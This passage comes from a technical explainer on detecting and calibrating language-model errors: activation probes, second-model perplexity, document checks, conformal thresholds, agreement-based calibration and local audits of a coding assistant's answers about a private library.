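A probe, a small classifier like the one Kapoor and colleagues trained on graded answers, needs only one answer from the model. Running it adds almost no computation because its input is internal activity that the model computes anyway.

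Detection depends heavily on which token's activity is used. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) measures the activity at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, instead of at the end of the sentence. This choice raised the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

The same study trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output alone. These results overstate the probes' practical usefulness because the study counted a reversed ranking as a success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.35 on a new dataset received a score of 0.65. Without graded answers from the new domain, a user couldn't tell that the ranking needed reversing. Transfer worked best between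 tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Repeated errors were hard to find in the activations too. A probe could recognise when a model gave more than ten different answers to a trivia question in 30 attempts, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For recognising when the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for the poor transfer. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prepared pairs of right and wrong answers, and calculated the difference between the average activity for each kind:

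$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}.$$

Removing this one direction from the activations reduced a probe's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499. Logistic regression reached 0.952, at least as good as twelve more elaborate designs. But $\delta$ pointed in a different direction for each dataset, roughly at right angles to the others. If a probe scores an activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$, its scores for wrong and right answers in a new domain differ on average by $w \cdot \delta_{\text{new}}$. This is zero when $w$ and $\delta_{\text{new}}$ are at right angles, so the probe will do little better than chance there, even if it did well on the dataset it was trained on.

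Published detector scores may not replicate even on familiar kinds of question. *PARALLAX* (2026) retested a range of detectors and found that five based on internal activity performed near chance on every test set. Two others, DRIFT and SAPLMA, consistently beat chance. On questions about popular misconceptions, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.729, while another detector, HalluShift, had 0.429.

Broader training data seem to help. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of long responses and mark whether it found support. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 with a small set of extra weights added to the model, compared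 with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The version with extra weights scored 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics, neither of which was in its training data.

These probes still produce many false alarms. The best ones catch about 70% of invented items when set to wrongly flag 10% of real items. If the assistant's answers contained 1,000 function names, 50 of them invented, such a probe would flag 35 invented names and 95 real ones, so about three out of four warnings would be false. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may actually be labelling errors. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text, their labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

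A company that uses a commercial model usually can't see the model's internal activity, but it can run the model's output through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The AUROC was lower on text from larger models, perhaps because they state correct facts that the smaller model doesn't know.

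For the private library, a list of its functions would identify invented names more reliably than any probe. Errors are harder to detect when every name is real but a claim about one of them is false, as when an answer applies the pandas rule to the company's `merge`. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for this kind of error.

### A second model's surprise

A second model can score an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the answer, and record the probability $q_t$ that it gives to each of the answer's $T$ tokens. Their score is the second model's perplexity,

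$$\text{perplexity} = (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T)^{-1/T}.$$

If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.005, the perplexity is 20, a sign that the models disagree.

The table compares this score with three other signals that need no labels. The AUROCs are averages over pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate than the first.

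| Signal | Extra work for each answer | Academic subjects | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's verdict, correct or not | It reads the answer | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's perplexity | It reads the answer | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Match with the second model's own answer | It writes an answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy | First model writes ten answers, and another groups them | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

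Perplexity worked much better than asking the second model for its opinion, and used the same amount of compute. Comparing answers worked best in mathematics, but one of the second models solved 90% of those problems, so its answers were nearly an answer key. The company has no model that accurate for its private code.

A correct answer in unusual words can also have high perplexity. When the two models lack the same facts, perplexity can detect errors worse than chance. On trivia questions where Qwen 7B was barely more accurate than Mistral 7B, Qwen's perplexity on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own token entropy reached 0.85. With `merge`, a second model trained on public code would give the pandas answer a high probability and the company's correct answer a low one, so the detector would flag correct answers.

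### Checking against documents and tools

A detector can catch the `merge` error if it has access to the company's rule. Methods such as SAFE and FActScore split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. This is slow and expensive because, as Obeso and colleagues point out, a single sentence can contain tens of claims, and each may require several searches and model calls.

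*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute. An "observer" model reads the supplied documents and the answer, and a probe on its internal activity predicts whether the documents support the answer. The method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. However, each probe works with only one observer, and its default threshold was even further from the best setting on a new dataset. The training and test labels also followed the same conventions, so a good test score could partly reflect those conventions.

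These methods are limited by the quality of their documents. If the page about `merge` is missing or out of date, a detector can at most report that it found no support. That still helps the programmer see which answers have no basis in the company's documents. Running the code can also expose the error, if someone has written a test for the local rule.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a person checks the answer. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use graded examples to make this decision with a statistical guarantee. The original version returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use a variant that decides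 when a model should answer and when it should abstain:

1. People grade a sample of the model's answers.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10% of the questions the model answers, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
3. For each possible threshold, a program counts the graded answers that pass and the errors among them. From these counts it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate.
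4. It picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is at most 10%. If there isn't one, the model abstains on everything.

If $n$ answers pass and none is wrong, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If all 25 answers in a sample are right, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is 11.3%, which is too high if the limit is 10%. Bringing the bound below 10% takes a sample of at least 29 answers if all are right, or at least 46 if one is wrong.

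The guarantee doesn't depend on how the score works, but if the score is poor, the model answers fewer questions. The guarantee does require the new questions to be exchangeable with the ones people graded, which means that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. The upper limit therefore doesn't apply to questions from another source.

Even a change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial. The company could likewise set a separate threshold for functions that share a name with a public one.

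Thresholds set on one dataset were often useless on another. With thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a hard academic test, the Qwen and Gemma models answered none of the school science questions in ARC Challenge. Llama answered 29% of them, compared with 70% when its threshold was set on ARC itself. When thresholds were transferred between two sets of open trivia-style questions, no model answered anything.

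These failures were safe in that the model gave no answers and so made no mistakes. Not all of them come from poor transfer. MMLU-Pro is so hard for these models that almost no threshold on it meets the 10% limit. On the trivia questions, even 500 graded examples from the test's own dataset were not enough.

The programmer faces the more dangerous case, in which the threshold was set on easy pandas questions and the new questions are harder. Changing the prompt had a similar effect in the study. When the Qwen model was prompted to reason first but kept the threshold set under the ordinary prompt, it got 20.3% of its answers wrong, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold under the reasoning prompt cut this to 6.7%, but the model then answered 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

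A modest number of labels from the target domain helps a lot. The table shows how much of ARC Llama could answer when the threshold was set using only graded ARC questions.

| Graded questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

Random grading mistakes mostly make the threshold stricter. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, the Qwen model answered 8.5% of the questions instead of 85%, with hardly any errors. Systematic mistakes are worse. If the person grading the company's answers also assumes the pandas rule, they will mark wrong answers as right, and the guarantee will be false.

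### Calibration from agreement alone

If the company has plenty of questions but no labels, it can adjust confidence scores to match how often the model agrees with itself. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows that two responses to each question are enough. Its method, BASC, measures how often the two responses agree across questions with similar confidence scores. If 100 questions have a score near 0.95 and the responses agree on 70 of them, BASC replaces 0.95 with 0.70. After this calibration, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

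The method was tested on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics and general questions. One version adjusts the token probability. Another trains a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict agreement, then adjusts the classifier's score. The last three columns show the calibration error when the method was prepared on different languages or datasets from those in the test.

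| Confidence score | ECE, same data | AUROC, same data | ECE, other languages | ECE, other mathematics | ECE, other general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability with BASC | 0.069 | 0.647 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Classifier with BASC | 0.083 | 0.685 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

The version with a classifier beat plain token probability in every column, but only slightly on other mathematics problems, where the simpler version made calibration worse. Neither version ranked answers especially well. Agreement among 100 samples reached an AUROC of 0.836 but took a hundred times the compute for each new question.

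BASC has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee concerns agreement. Let $C$ be the adjusted confidence, $S$ the probability that another response would agree, and $Z$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\bigr| \le \bigl|\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\bigr| + \bigl|\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\bigr|.$$

With enough questions from the same source, BASC makes the first term on the right small. The second term is the gap between agreement and accuracy, which BASC can't reduce. If the assistant gives the pandas answer 80% of the time on questions where only 10% of its answers are right, the confidence in that answer will be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of agreement but far too high as an estimate of correctness.

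### Comparing the methods

| Method | Labels needed | Access needed | Behaviour in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | About ten answers to each question | Finds varying errors but misses repeated ones |
| Activation probe | Hundreds or thousands | Internal activity, possibly of an open model that reads the text | Often falls towards chance |
| Second model's perplexity | None | Token probabilities from the second model | Can reverse if both models lack the same fact |
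| Document or tool check | None, unless it uses a probe | Relevant documents, or a way to run the code | Works where the documents or tests cover the domain |
| Conformal threshold | At least 29, and preferably 100 or more | Any confidence score | The guarantee no longer applies |
| Agreement-based calibration | None | Two answers to each of several hundred questions | Usually still helps, but inherits repeated errors |
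| Local audit | About 100 for overall accuracy | Only the answers | Measures the new domain directly |

If a model keeps making the same error about `merge`, the company can realistically detect it only by checking the answers against company documents or code, or by having someone who knows the rule audit them.

### What a hundred labels buy

In a local audit, a person who knows the domain grades a random sample of the assistant's answers. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

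$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 answers and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points. A programmer who finds 45 right answers out of 100 can conclude that the true accuracy is probably between 35% and 55%. This is enough to show that the assistant does much worse than it did on the public library, where it achieved 88%. Halving the margin requires 400 answers.

The same 100 answers also show roughly whether the model's confidence scores help separate right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right and the scores rank them no better than chance, the margin of error for the AUROC is about 0.11. An audit of this size could distinguish a good signal with an AUROC of 0.75 from a worthless one at 0.50, but it could not reliably distinguish 0.60 from 0.50.

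Confident errors are harder to find because they may be rare. Suppose the assistant gives at least 95% confidence to a fifth of its answers, and 5% of these confident answers are wrong. A random sample of 100 answers will include about 20 confident ones, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 are right. If the auditor draws all 100 from the confident answers instead, about five will be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right is below 1%.

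When an auditor finds no errors among $n$ answers, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$. A hundred confident answers without a mistake therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. Letting the assistant act without review whenever it is 99% confident would require about 300 answers without a mistake. The auditor should report the confident sample separately from the random one, because combining them would give a misleading overall accuracy.

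### Auditing a self-training loop

Self-training changes a model's confidence as well as its answers, so one audit before training isn't enough. Xie and colleagues found that training a Qwen3 model on correct answers made its confidence more reliable, but using GRPO or DPO on the same tasks made it less reliable. GRPO and DPO are common in self-training, so a confidence threshold that was safe before training may be unsafe a few rounds later.

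The company could audit its loop as follows:

1. Before training, people who know the library write test questions and answers. They keep these out of the training data and include a separate group on local rules that differ from public ones.
2. After each round, they record the assistant's accuracy and average confidence on the same questions, for each group.
3. They also draw a fresh sample from the assistant's most confident answers to everyday questions and grade it by hand.
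4. They decide in advance what will stop the training, such as a fall in accuracy on local rules or a widening gap between confidence and accuracy.

The table shows what such an audit would record in each round for the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 400 of which have a local rule. The figures are illustrative and are calculated from the earlier formula for majority-vote training, with $\beta = 1$.

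| Rounds of training | Agreement | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, local rules | Gap between agreement and overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 52% | 10% | 28 points |
| 1 | 92% | 57% | 4% | 35 points |
| 2 | 97% | 59% | 2% | 38 points |
| 3 | 99% | 60% | 1% | 39 points |

After the first round, the widening gap and the falling accuracy on local rules both signal a problem, even though overall accuracy keeps rising. The sample of confident answers reveals the problem even before training. The assistant is equally sure of its answers in both groups, so about eight of the 20 confident answers would be wrong.

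Reusing the same test questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the assistant answers the same 100 questions in two rounds, and in the second round it gets 12 wrong that it previously got right and four right that it previously got wrong. The net loss is eight points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{12+4} = 4$. If the auditor had drawn 100 new questions for each round, the standard error of the difference would have been about seven points, and a loss of eight could easily have been chance.

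However, scores on the fixed questions become less trustworthy if the company also uses them to choose which version to keep. If ten versions were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of five points, the highest-scoring one would, on average, look almost eight points better than it was. The company should therefore set aside another group of questions and use it only once, to grade the version it has chosen.
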